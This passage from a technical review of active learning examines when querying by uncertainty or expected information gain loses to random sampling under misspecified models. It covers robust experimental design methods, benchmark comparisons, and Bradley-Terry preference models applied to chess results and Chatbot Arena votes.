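labels, while random sampling needs about d/ε + dν/ε². When ν is much smaller than ε, the logarithmic term dominates and the saving is exponential, as in binary search. As ε shrinks below ν, the other term takes over and the saving levels off at a factor of about 1/ν, apart from θ. Mussmann and Liang's result for uncertainty sampling has the same dependence on error, though they reached it by a different route.

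The factor θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how widely the near-best classifiers disagree. For a given fraction r, these are the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most r of the cases. Dividing the share of cases on which any of them disagree by r gives a ratio, and θ is the largest such ratio over all r. For cutoffs on a line, θ is at most 2, because cutoffs that close to the best one can disagree only about cases just to either side of it. For intervals, θ can be very large. If the best answer is "no" almost everywhere, a classifier that says "yes" on a tiny interval is near-best wherever that interval lies, so the near-best classifiers disagree about every case. Hanneke's optimal learner avoids θ in the leading term.

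A related quantity, the star number, is the size of the largest set of cases in which some classifier's answer on any one case can change without changing its answers on the rest. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) states that, without noise or misfit, exponentially fast learning from a pool is possible exactly when this number is finite. The star number is 2 for cutoffs and infinite for intervals.

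No query rule can remove the ν²/ε² term in general. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension d, there is a distribution on which every active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, recount a simpler argument by Kääriäinen from 2006. Suppose every case is identical and the chance of a "yes" is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, or about 10,000 when ε is 1%, and choosing which cases to label can't reduce that number because the cases are all the same.

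Dasgupta and others require a prediction on every case and compare the learner with the best classifier in its class. Zhu and Nowak relax that standard by letting the classifier decline to answer, for a penalty slightly below the error rate of a random guess. Their learner stops requesting labels for cases where it has shown that both labels are almost equally likely, and the number of labels it needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Their main guarantee assumes that the learner's class contains the true probabilities, but Zhu and Nowak also give an extension for wrong models.

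These lower bounds describe the hardest distributions, and a particular problem may be much easier. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) therefore compares its method with the best possible algorithm for the given problem. For a class of N classifiers, the method needs at most on the order of log N times as many queries as that algorithm.

Keeping a list of every plausible classifier also takes too much computation to be practical for most classes. The 2007 method avoids the list by refitting twice for each new case, once with each possible label, and comparing the results. But each refit must find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. Zhu and Nowak note that this is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Uncertainty sampling needs only one ordinary refit for each label it acquires.

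## What goes wrong when a Bayesian learner asks the question it expects to learn most from?

A Bayesian learner considers every setting θ of its parameters, whereas uncertainty sampling relies on a single fitted model. The Bayesian learner asks the question whose answer it expects to best distinguish the settings. This makes it less likely to settle on one too early, but it doesn't help if every setting has the same flaw.

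For a question x with possible answers y, the expected information gain is

EIG(x) = average of [log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)].

The average is over settings θ drawn from the learner's current beliefs and answers y drawn from the model under each θ. The first probability is the probability of the answer when θ is known. The second is the learner's prediction, averaged over the settings it considers possible. The gain is large when the learner can't predict the answer now but could if it knew θ.

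The gain is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Suppose the laboratory has narrowed its cutoff to two equally likely values, 0.3 and 0.7, and assumes its assays are never wrong. Testing a molecule at 0.5 gains 1 bit, because the result rules out one of the two values. Testing one at 0.9 gains nothing, because it would bind under either cutoff. If the laboratory assumes that one assay in ten is wrong, the gain at 0.5 falls to 0.53 bits.

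Suppose that molecules bind above 0.3, except in the band from 0.45 to 0.55 that misled binary search. The trusting laboratory tests the molecule at 0.5, gets a negative result and becomes certain that the cutoff is 0.7. It has gained the full bit of information and sees no reason to test further, but its cutoff misclassifies 30% of molecules, whereas a cutoff of 0.3 would have misclassified 10%. The formula measures how much more certain the learner becomes, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

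*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* points out that such a learner relies on its model twice, to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Because the laboratory's model was wrong, the laboratory overestimated how much it would learn from the test at 0.5 and then misinterpreted the result.

MacKay warned of this weakness in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992). The paper gives three ways to score how informative a measurement is expected to be, which differ in what the learner wants information about. All three assume that the hypothesis space is correct, which MacKay says in the abstract "may prove to be their main weakness".

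The formula also leaves out the target distribution. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, by Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, notes that a learner seeking information about its parameters may therefore ask about cases that hardly matter for prediction. The paper proposes measuring the information gained about predictions instead. This makes the questions more relevant, but the predictions still come from the learner's own model.

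### The same questions, whatever the truth

For linear regression with normal noise of variance s, the formula reduces to

EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + v(x)/s),

where v(x) is the learner's remaining variance about the height of its line at x. The learner should therefore ask wherever v(x) is largest. The answers don't enter v(x) at all, so the learner could write out its whole list of questions before the experiment began. For a straight line, it ends up with the design that put half the labels at each end and missed the curve.

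Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this on quadratic curves. The target distribution was uniform from 0 to 100, and the noise had a standard deviation of 100. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, the learner asked 100 questions and fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic. Active querying reduced the loss faster than random sampling and reached the same final level when the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic. When the learner fitted a line, active querying ended with a higher loss than random sampling. By this definition only the line was misspecified, because the cubic class, though richer than necessary, still contains the true curve.

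Sloman and colleagues measured misfit by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the best fit. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They measured harm as the proportion by which the active learner's loss exceeded that of the best fit. In the workshop version of the paper, they report a correlation of 0.95 between misfit and harm for the line.

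In linear regression, the learner asks the same questions however curved the true function is. The expected explanation, that a more mistaken model would choose worse questions, therefore can't account for the correlation. Instead, more misfit makes the same unrepresentative sample more harmful.

### Does assuming more noise help?

When Sloman and colleagues then had the learner assume noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the true value, the excess loss from active querying disappeared. Assuming more noise also slightly changes which questions the learner asks, so they reran the test with the questions chosen under the original assumption. The improvement was nearly identical, so almost all of it came from wider predictions.

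However, this doesn't show that the fitted line improved. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a prediction by the squared gap between the line and the answer, divided by twice the assumed noise variance. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation by ten divides this penalty by a hundred for the same gap. With the questions and answers unchanged, the line can move only because the learner's prior beliefs now carry more weight.

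The measure of misfit has a similar problem. Its largest value fell from 4.44 to 1.85 when the learner assumed more noise, but even a line passing exactly through the truth would score 1.81, because the assumed noise is wrong. Assuming more noise therefore mainly reduces overconfidence. That is valuable when people act on the stated uncertainty, but it barely moves a badly placed line. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge the further drawback that the learner can draw only weaker conclusions from the same data.

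In a classification version, the truth was a quadratic logistic curve and the learner fitted a linear one. Active querying had a higher loss than random sampling at all three noise levels tested. The gap shrank when the learner assumed more noise, but it never closed.

### A preference the model cannot express

The same paper includes a simulated preference experiment. Each question offers a gamble, which wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L, against the certainty of no change. The learner assumes that people follow expected utility theory, which in this simplified form values the gamble at

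V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α,

with a single unknown α between 0 and 1. The chance of accepting the gamble is a logistic function of V, as in a Bradley-Terry model where the sure option has a score of zero.

The simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It distorts the probabilities and multiplies losses by a factor, here between 1 and 2, because people tend to dislike losing more than they like winning. In each of 1,000 simulations, the learner had 200 random gambles to choose from and asked 100 questions.

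When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, active querying reached the best fit sooner than random sampling. When they followed prospect theory, active querying had systematically higher loss than random sampling. Greater misfit again went with greater harm, though the relationship was weaker than in the regressions. Assuming noisier choices again reduced the harm.

Choosing questions by expected information gain can lead a learner to avoid those that would reveal its mistake. For an even chance of winning or losing $10, the two terms of V cancel for every α, so the learner always predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. Someone who weighs losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains, with α at 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, would accept only 31% of the time. Repeating this question would reveal the misfit, but its expected information gain is zero because no value of α changes the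 prediction. The learner would therefore ask it only if no other question had a positive expected gain, while random sampling would ask it as often as it occurs.

### Which part of the error can the data change?

In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski split the error of a misspecified model into three parts. Write f* for the true function, f̄ for the best fit and f̂ for the function the learner has fitted. Averaging over the target distribution,

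error = average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

The first part, misspecification bias, is the error of the best fit, and no choice of data can change it. The second, estimation bias, is the distance between the learner's fit and the best fit. It depends on which questions the learner asks and how many.

The third part is a cross term, which also depends on the data. Suppose the truth at some point is 10 and the best fit is 8, an error of 2. If the learner's fit is 7, it falls another 1 below the best fit, and the squared error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, where the last 4 is the cross term. If the learner's fit is 9, its deviation from the best fit is toward the truth, so the cross term is negative and the squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. The paper calls the first case error amplification and the second de-amplification.

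If the learner's fit belongs to the class, a negative cross term can at most cancel the estimation bias, because by definition no member of the class has a lower average error than the best fit. The learner's fit may still have a lower error than the best fit at particular points.

In linear regression the cross term is zero, because the best fit's errors are uncorrelated with every function in the class. The limit error of the line fitted to y = x² therefore had only two parts, the best fit's error and the squared distance between the two flat lines. The cross term matters only for models that are nonlinear in their parameters.

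### A query rule for wrong models

The same paper proposes a query rule called R-IDeA, short for representative, informative and de-amplifying. It scores each candidate question by multiplying three factors:

EIG(x) × (1 − λ · D₁/D₀) × S(x).

D₀ is the distance between the questions asked so far and a sample from the target distribution, and D₁ is that distance after adding x. The second factor therefore favours questions that make the data more representative. The weight λ sets the strength of this preference, and at λ = 0 the factor has no effect. A simpler rule, R-I, uses only the first two factors.

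The factor S(x) is meant to find points where the learner's error and the best fit's error currently add to each other, since a label there should help most. The learner has access to neither the truth nor the best fit, so it trains a second model to fit the same data but differ from the first. S(x) is close to 1 where the two models differ by much more than a threshold τ, and close to 0 where they differ by much less.

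The paper argues that the errors are guaranteed to add up if the learner's fit is far enough from the best fit. But the errors can have opposite signs however large the distance is. For example, if the best fit is 0.1 too low at some point and the learner's fit is 10 above the best fit, the errors partly cancel. In practice, S(x) favours points where the learner's fit seems far from the best fit in either direction, which could still be useful because it targets estimation bias.

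The first experiment supports this reading. As in the line-and-curve example, the learner fitted a straight line to a curve. The true function was 1 + 2x − 0.5x², with slight noise added, and the target distribution was uniform from −4 to 4. The learner received 10 labels in each of 20 runs. R-I had a lower error than both random sampling and expected information gain, and R-IDeA had the lowest error. Since the model is linear, the cross term is zero, so R-IDeA's advantage must come from lower estimation bias.

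The other two experiments used nonlinear models. In one, the learner took 30 readings of signal strength to locate two sources, while assuming a background signal a quarter of its true level and sources 2.5 times too strong. In the other, it chose 10 blood-sampling times after a dose, using a model with two absorption pathways when the true process had one. R-IDeA's questions were the least representative of any method's, but it again had the lowest error in the main comparisons, so asking representative questions is not the only way to do well.

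These results depend on how λ and the threshold τ are set. For the blood samples, R-IDeA did better than random sampling with λ at 1 and worse with λ at 0.25, where expected information gain has most of the influence. Both rules also did worse than random sampling, with λ at 0.25, when the learner fitted a straight line to the cubic curve. But in the search for signal sources, R-IDeA did worse than random sampling even with λ at 1. The best τ also varied, from 0.5 for the straight line to 10 for the blood samples. The paper gives no method for choosing either value without knowing the truth, so someone with a new problem can't count on the reported advantage.

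### Other robust designs

Several recent proposals leave the target distribution aside and change how the learner measures information or interprets answers.

*Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (Yang, Dong and Wu, 2026) compares two measures of how much an answer changes the learner's beliefs. Expected information gain uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be very large when a wrong model concentrates the learner's beliefs in the wrong place. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move. In a search for the source of a signal, expected information gain led to faster learning when the model was right, but the Wasserstein distance was more robust when the model was wrong.

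However, the Wasserstein distance can give a question a high score because the answer moves probability a long way, even if it leaves more uncertainty than another answer would. Suppose a parameter is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, becoming certain that it is 0 scores 0.58. Remaining undecided between 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.94, only because those values are near the edge and most of the probability has to move further.

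*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game in which the learner picks its questions and an opponent then picks the truth that makes them least informative, within a set distance of the learner's model. In the solution, the learner raises each answer's likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 when updating its beliefs, so every answer counts for less. It also chooses questions using a more cautious measure of information. For α close to 1, this measure is roughly the ordinary expected information gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain, so it penalises questions whose information gain is more variable.

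For normal noise, raising the likelihood to the power α is the same as assuming a noise variance 1/α times as large. The tenfold noise standard deviation in Sloman and colleagues' experiment corresponds to α = 0.01. For a given set of questions, changing α doesn't change the limit fit, because the same setting still best explains the answers.

In a linear regression test by Abdulsamad and colleagues, chosen questions beat random ones at every α. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the error was 0.257 with chosen questions and 0.682 with random ones. This is consistent with the earlier failures because the model had the right line, although the noise had more extreme values than it assumed. By Bach's condition, a model with the right expected outcome everywhere converges to the same fit whichever cases the learner queries.

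The second test estimated two success rates by dividing 100 people between two groups. Ordinary expected information gain put 41 people in the first group and had an error of 0.106. The lowest error, 0.071, came at α = 0.147, where the robust design put nobody in the first group, so the learner's estimate of that group's success rate came entirely from its prior beliefs. That design may be sensible for guarding against a worst case, but it would be an odd way to compare two groups.

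*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that the experimenter chooses. Some loss functions give less weight to answers far from the prediction. The learner uses the same loss to update its beliefs and to calculate the Gibbs expected information gain, the measure it uses to choose questions.

In one of their tests, again about preferences, a simulated person compares two baskets of goods on a sliding scale, and the learner asks 10 questions. For this task, the loss raised the likelihood to the power 0.6, labelled "tempered" below. To create outliers, the experimenters gave each answer a 40% chance of being shifted downwards. The table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.03.

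| Choice of questions | Updating | Correct model | Outliers | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | ordinary | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Expected information gain | tempered | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Random | tempered | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Gibbs expected information gain | tempered | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |

With outliers and tempered updating, questions chosen at random did better than those chosen by ordinary expected information gain. But the gap was about as large when the model was correct, so a wrong model can't be the whole explanation. The learner could only approximate its beliefs and each question's expected gain, and those approximations may have led to poor choices.

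In a blood-sampling task where the model was correct, the version of the method that was most robust to outliers predicted the distribution of outcomes much less accurately than the ordinary design did.

Barlas and colleagues test only outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, not models with the wrong functional form. R-IDeA, which was designed for such models, did poorly when they added outliers to a linear regression. Its error was 3.16, compared with 2.70 for ordinary expected information gain and 2.47 for their own method. They suggest that R-IDeA cannot discard corrupted answers.

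## How often does active learning lose to random sampling in practice, and is a wrong model the reason?

Most of the failures described so far come from data that researchers built to produce them. Benchmarks instead test query rules on ordinary data sets. Experimenters hide labels they already have, reveal only those a query rule selects, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

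### What the benchmarks found

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran about 4.6 million combinations of settings on 92 data sets. They trained small neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest gap between classes). Of the 24 query-rule implementations, only those of margin sampling ranked above random sampling overall. Margin sampling queries the case with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most likely classes. But on most data sets the rules differed by less than 1%.

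The ranking probably makes the other rules look worse than they are. Li (2020) points out in *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency* that with only two classes, margin sampling and the other common forms of uncertainty sampling all pick the same case. Differences between them must therefore come from data with more classes, from details of the code, or from failed runs, which Gonsior and colleagues scored as zero. A rule that is slow or often crashes can rank below random sampling even if it chooses good cases.

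Small benchmarks can also contradict each other by chance. When Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of their results, the ranking of query rules became stable only at about 4,000 combinations, and several earlier benchmarks had fewer than 1,000. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) describes a 2018 comparison of seven query rules on environmental sound recordings. Margin sampling was the only rule that never beat random sampling.

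Active querying did better in a recent test with a pretrained model. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) used TabICL, which learned from a large collection of artificial tables and can predict the missing labels in a new table from its labelled rows, without further training. The test covered 20 data sets, most with a budget of 100 labels. The table compares four query rules with random sampling at the end of the budget. The score is Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true labels and 1 for perfect agreement. Gaps of up to 0.005 count as ties.

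| Query rule | Won | Tied | Lost | Average difference in κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 16 | 2 | 2 | +0.04 |
| Margin sampling | 14 | 0 | 6 | +0.03 |
| Hybrid | 10 | 3 | 7 | +0.01 |
| Core-set | 5 | 3 | 12 | −0.02 |

EPIC estimates how much an answer would reveal about the model's predictions on the target cases. The hybrid rule picks a varied batch from the more uncertain half of the pool. Core-set ignores uncertainty and picks cases far from those already labelled. EPIC had an advantage because it had access to the test cases, though not their labels. Simply labelling the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen test cases beat random sampling on 13 of the 20 data sets, by average κ over the whole run.

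*Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Treerath and Pittorino, 2026) used the same 20 data sets a few months before Frey's test and found different failures. It used a similar pretrained model, TabPFN, and scored each rule by its average κ over the run. Random sampling matched or beat all four active rules on three data sets. In Frey's test, margin sampling finished ahead of random sampling on all three. A loss on one data set can therefore depend on the model and on when the experimenter measures performance.

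In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found that active querying improved on random sampling by 1–4% on three image data sets, while pretraining the network and training it on altered copies of the labelled images brought improvements of up to 60%. When they combined these methods with active querying, margin sampling and two newer rules still beat random sampling, but core-set sometimes only matched it or did worse.

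Yang and Loog (2018) compared query rules for logistic regression on 47 data sets and, according to Gonsior and colleagues' summary, found that none consistently beat random sampling. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, tested four query rules on five text data sets with seven kinds of classifier. Active querying did worse than random sampling in 52% of comparisons and was 0.7% worse on average. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) compared seven query rules on ten text tasks and found that their ranking changed with both the task and the language model used to represent the text.

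### Where active querying clearly wins

One clear success for active learning comes from chemistry, where models predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Each label usually requires a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing time. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) started with 50 labelled structures and added 150 in each of 20 rounds. Two rules for choosing structures, both using a pretrained model's internal representations, beat random sampling on all three data sets, for energies and for the larger errors in forces. A rule based on disagreement among several models had mixed results.

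The gains were greater for root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, than for average absolute error. For a car-part design task, *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) compared active querying at about 76,000 labels with the best result for random sampling, at 60,000. Active querying explained more of the variance (98.4% against 97.4%), a measure that also gives large errors extra weight, but its average absolute error was a quarter higher. It had removed some large errors and added many small ones, so which method is better depends on which errors matter to the user.

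Many of active learning's clearest wins involve a pretrained model, which starts with a useful representation of the data. In Frey's test, EPIC needed a median of 63 labels for every 100 that random sampling needed to reach the same κ. Low attainable error also seems to help, as Mussmann and Liang's formula predicts. Margin sampling's largest gain in Frey's test was on a data set where it reached a κ of 0.975, against 0.855 for random sampling. Its largest loss was on a software-defect data set where no rule exceeded a κ of 0.18. But margin sampling also lost narrowly on two easy data sets where every rule scored above 0.9.

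### Explanations that need no wrong model

A learner with very few labels may estimate its own uncertainty poorly, which is called the cold-start problem. On Frey's eight larger data sets, with 1% of the pool labelled, TabICL reached 51% of its fully labelled κ when EPIC chose the points and 60% when the hybrid rule, which also seeks variety, chose them. With 10% labelled, EPIC led by 87% to 82%. Both rules are active, so this doesn't show random sampling winning, but it does show a weakness that passes as labels accumulate, unlike a worse limit fit.

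*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2023) proves that active learning can lose to random sampling in logistic regression when the data have many more features than labels, even if the learner knows the right boundary. Cold start can't explain this failure, and neither can label noise or a wrong model, because the proof assumes noiseless labels and a correct model.

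A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose each case has 1,000 standard normal features, and its label depends only on whether the first feature is positive. With 100 labelled cases, many boundaries separate the two classes perfectly, and logistic regression without a penalty converges to the one with the widest margin. Its weights are roughly the average of the labelled cases, after flipping the sign of every feature in the negative cases.

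In a random sample of 100 cases, this average gives the useful feature a weight of about 0.8, which is the feature's typical size. The other 999 features mostly cancel out, but their leftover weights have a combined size of about √(999/100), or 3.2, so the classifier is wrong on about 42% of new cases. If the learner instead labels ten random cases and 90 that lie almost exactly on the true boundary, the useful feature is close to zero in those 90, and its weight falls to about 0.08. The leftover weights stay at 3.2, and the error rises to about 49%.

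Țifrea and colleagues also tested 15 real data sets with more than 100 features each. They removed the cases that a linear classifier got wrong, so that a linear model could fit the rest. On most data sets, random sampling was more likely than margin sampling to give the lower error over a wide range of budgets, up to a quarter of the number of features. Margin sampling did even worse when it chose cases using the boundary fitted to all the data. It eventually did better than random sampling as the budget grew, so its disadvantage was higher error at smaller budgets, not a worse fit in the limit.

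Noisy labels can also increase the error of a learner that queries near its decision boundary. Li used two normally distributed classes on a line, centred at −1 and 1 with variance 0.25, for which logistic regression is the right model. At a distance of 0.1 from the true boundary, the likelier label is correct only 69% of the time. When Li added up to 100 labels from this region to a small starting set, the classifier's error rose. In the worst case, the labels reversed the classifier's predictions, making it wrong 97.5% of the time. Since the model is right, enough labels should correct this. In real data, cases with unpredictable labels can appear anywhere, and Treerath and Pittorino warn that uncertainty sampling may keep selecting outliers for this reason.

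Many systems request labels in batches, and the most uncertain cases in a batch may be near-copies. Ghose and Nguyen compared batches of 200 and 500 labels and found no overall difference in the advantage over random sampling, except that smaller batches worked better with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The test is weak because both batches are large and the size of the starting set changed with batch size. It can't show how much redundancy hurts performance compared with querying one case at a time.

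The last explanation is that regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from becoming too confident, can weaken as labels accumulate. In the logistic regression software Li used, the loss is a sum over all labels while the penalty stays fixed. This rarely matters with random labels, but Li let the learner query the same case more than once, and it ended up alternating between two cases on opposite sides of its boundary. As the penalty's relative effect shrank, the model grew more confident and its log loss, which is especially high for confident mistakes, rose.

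When Li averaged the loss instead of summing it, the penalty kept its strength and the rise disappeared. Li reports this fix for log loss but not for the error rate, so it is evidence about the model's reported confidence more than its accuracy. In the same example, ordinary querying without repeats did not show the rise even before this change.

### Labels that one model chooses for another

If labels mainly reflect the peculiarities of the model used to choose them, they should help another model less, or even harm it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace studied this in 2019 because labelled data often outlast the model used to select them, so a later "successor" model has to learn from the same labels.

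In a recent test by Frey, TabICL selected which examples to label in the 20 data sets, and two tree-based models, CatBoost and XGBoost, were then trained on those examples. The table shows their average κ once the labeling budget was used up.

| Source of the labels | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| The tree model itself, by margin sampling | 0.525 | 0.498 |
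| TabICL, by margin sampling | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| TabICL, by EPIC | 0.543 | 0.530 |

In this test, choosing which examples to label with a better model was more useful than choosing them with the model to be trained. EPIC's choices raised the κ of both tree models by 0.043 over random labels, the same gain as for TabICL itself. The two rows for margin sampling differ only in the model that made the choices. XGBoost learned more from TabICL's choices than from its own, while CatBoost did about equally well with either.

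On images, *Boosting Active Learning with Knowledge Transfer* (2025) reports a smaller success. A 50-layer network learned best from images that an 18-layer network of the same family had selected with the paper's own rule. The two networks are similar, so this is an easy test.

Reusing actively chosen labels to train a different model is riskier when the model that chose them is too simple. *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning* (van Tulder, 2012) shows this with four groups of cases on a line. Two large groups in the middle, each with 49% of the cases, have opposite labels. A small group at each end, with 1% of the cases, has the opposite label to its large neighbour. A linear classifier can do no better than a cutoff between the large groups, so it queries mostly there. A more flexible classifier could also get the small groups right, but the labels chosen by the linear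 classifier include few examples of them. When there were few labels, the flexible classifier did worse with these labels than with random ones.

Here, active learning harms a model that can fit the data because the points to label were selected using a model that can't. Van Tulder argues that transfer is guaranteed to succeed only if the model used for selection can represent everything that the model later trained on the labels can. Switching to a richer model after collecting the labels breaks that condition.

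On five further data sets, van Tulder used a linear classifier to choose which examples to label for training six other kinds of classifier. The chosen examples sometimes worked better than random ones, for example in recognising handwritten Arabic words, and sometimes worse. Importance weights did not reliably help. Van Tulder doesn't report how well the linear classifier itself learned from the examples it chose in these experiments, so a failure could be due to poor transfer or a poor choice of examples.

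### Which experiments could isolate a wrong model?

Several of these causes can act in the same experiment. To isolate misspecification, an experimenter has to keep the data, query rule and label budget fixed and change only how well the model class can match the truth. Sloman et al. and Sugiyama did this in their curve-fitting simulations and found that misfit did cause the losses. They could run this test only because they knew the true curve.

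With real data, an experimenter can enlarge the model class and see whether the losses to random sampling shrink. Ghose and Nguyen did something close to this by running the same query rules with seven classifiers. Six combined either a linear support vector machine or a random forest with one of three numerical representations of the text, and the seventh was RoBERTa.

| Classifier | Comparisons below random sampling | Average effect |
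|---|---|---|
| Linear, simple word vectors | 62% | −1.9% |
| Linear, MPNet representation | 64% | −1.5% |
| Random forest, simple word vectors | 47% | −0.3% |
| Random forest, MPNet representation | 60% | −1.2% |
| RoBERTa | 8% | +1.0% |

RoBERTa's result is what we would expect if misfit caused the losses, but the other rows fit that explanation less well. Representations from MPNet, a pretrained language model, carry much more information than simple word vectors, yet switching to them made active querying lose more often with both kinds of classifier. RoBERTa also differs from the others in its training and in how well its probabilities match the true frequencies, so its advantage may have another cause.

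Țifrea and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the misfit by deleting the cases that a linear classifier got wrong. Margin sampling still lost to random sampling at small budgets, and the pattern was similar on the original data. So a wrong model isn't needed to explain the losses on data with many features and few labels. Gonsior and colleagues' grid can't settle whether the same is true of other data, because all three of their models were flexible, with no rigid one for comparison.

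A better test would train a rigid model and a flexible model on both actively chosen and randomly sampled points, and keep increasing the number of labels. If a wrong model is the reason active learning loses, its disadvantage should persist for the rigid model but disappear for the flexible one. If the cause is instead cold start, noise or high dimension, the disadvantage should fade for both. Many benchmarks stop too early to show this, often at 100 labels.

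Such a test should also record more than one measure of error, because a wrong model can sometimes favour active querying on one measure but not another. Li placed one class in the middle of a line and split the other between the two sides, so no single cutoff could separate them. If the classes are equally common, the best cutoff misclassifies one outer group, or 25% of cases. Logistic regression fitted to randomly sampled points can have an error rate as high as 50%. Uncertainty sampling from a larger pool ignored one outer group and brought the error rate close to 25%, but its log loss became worse. Active querying would therefore beat random sampling in a benchmark that scored accuracy but lose in one that scored log loss.

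## What does a wrong Bradley-Terry model learn from pairs it chose itself?

The scores that a wrong Bradley-Terry model learns depend on which pairs the learner compares, as Bach's rule implies. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the rule's version for comparisons. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are as close to the true ones as the model allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

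The Bradley-Terry model seems to be wrong for most real comparisons. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested it on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go, Scrabble and votes on chatbots. They split each set in half and checked whether a quantity computed from one half could improve the model's fit to the other. If the model were right, this quantity would not help, but it improved the fit on all eight sets by more than chance could explain.

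### How the model fails

One way a Bradley-Terry model can fail is when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, while Bob ranks them green, red, blue and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how a population can lack a favourite. When fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry gives all three colours the same score and predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, although the true split is 67 to 33.

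A single judge can produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles when GPT-4-Turbo compared other models' answers, and found more when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles can arise because a language model's choices mix several coherent orderings, just as pooling Ana's, Bob's and Carla's orderings creates cycles.

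When groups disagree, the model can also fail to put a clear favourite first. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two of five people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But everyone prefers red to green, so red has seven wins, blue six and green two. Bradley-Terry puts red first when it is fitted to equal numbers of each pair, but it would put blue first if green were removed.

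The third failure is that the probabilities may not fit any set of scores, even if everyone agrees on the order. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than the scores implied, as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger. The effect was smaller between different sizes of one model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a judge probably compares them on the few details where they differ.

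Stretching the gap by 37% causes only a modest error in any one prediction, such as turning 70% into 76%, and Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error could matter more for a learner that seeks out close pairs, because near-copies often have close scores. Suppose a model has five versions, each 0.2 points better than the last when judged against unrelated models. Comparisons between neighbouring versions will stretch each gap to about 0.27. If the oldest version is equal to an outside model, the newest should beat that model 69% of the time. A learner that compared only neighbouring versions, and linked them to the outside model through the oldest, would predict 75%.

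*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) used 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models and rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that the win rates came from a single score for each model. The votes pool many prompts and people, so one person's judgments of answers to one prompt could still be consistent with a single score for each answer. A reward model, which scores each answer given its prompt, might therefore fit better than a leaderboard.

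### What equal sampling recovers

A wrong Bradley-Terry model can still give a sensible ranking if the comparisons are balanced. At the best fit, the scores satisfy one condition for each item i:

average predicted chance that i wins = average rate at which i really wins,

where both averages run over i's opponents, as often as i met them. Now suppose that every item faces the same mix of opponents. The left-hand side is then the same function of the score for every item, and it rises with the score. An item with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score, whether or not the individual probabilities fit the model.

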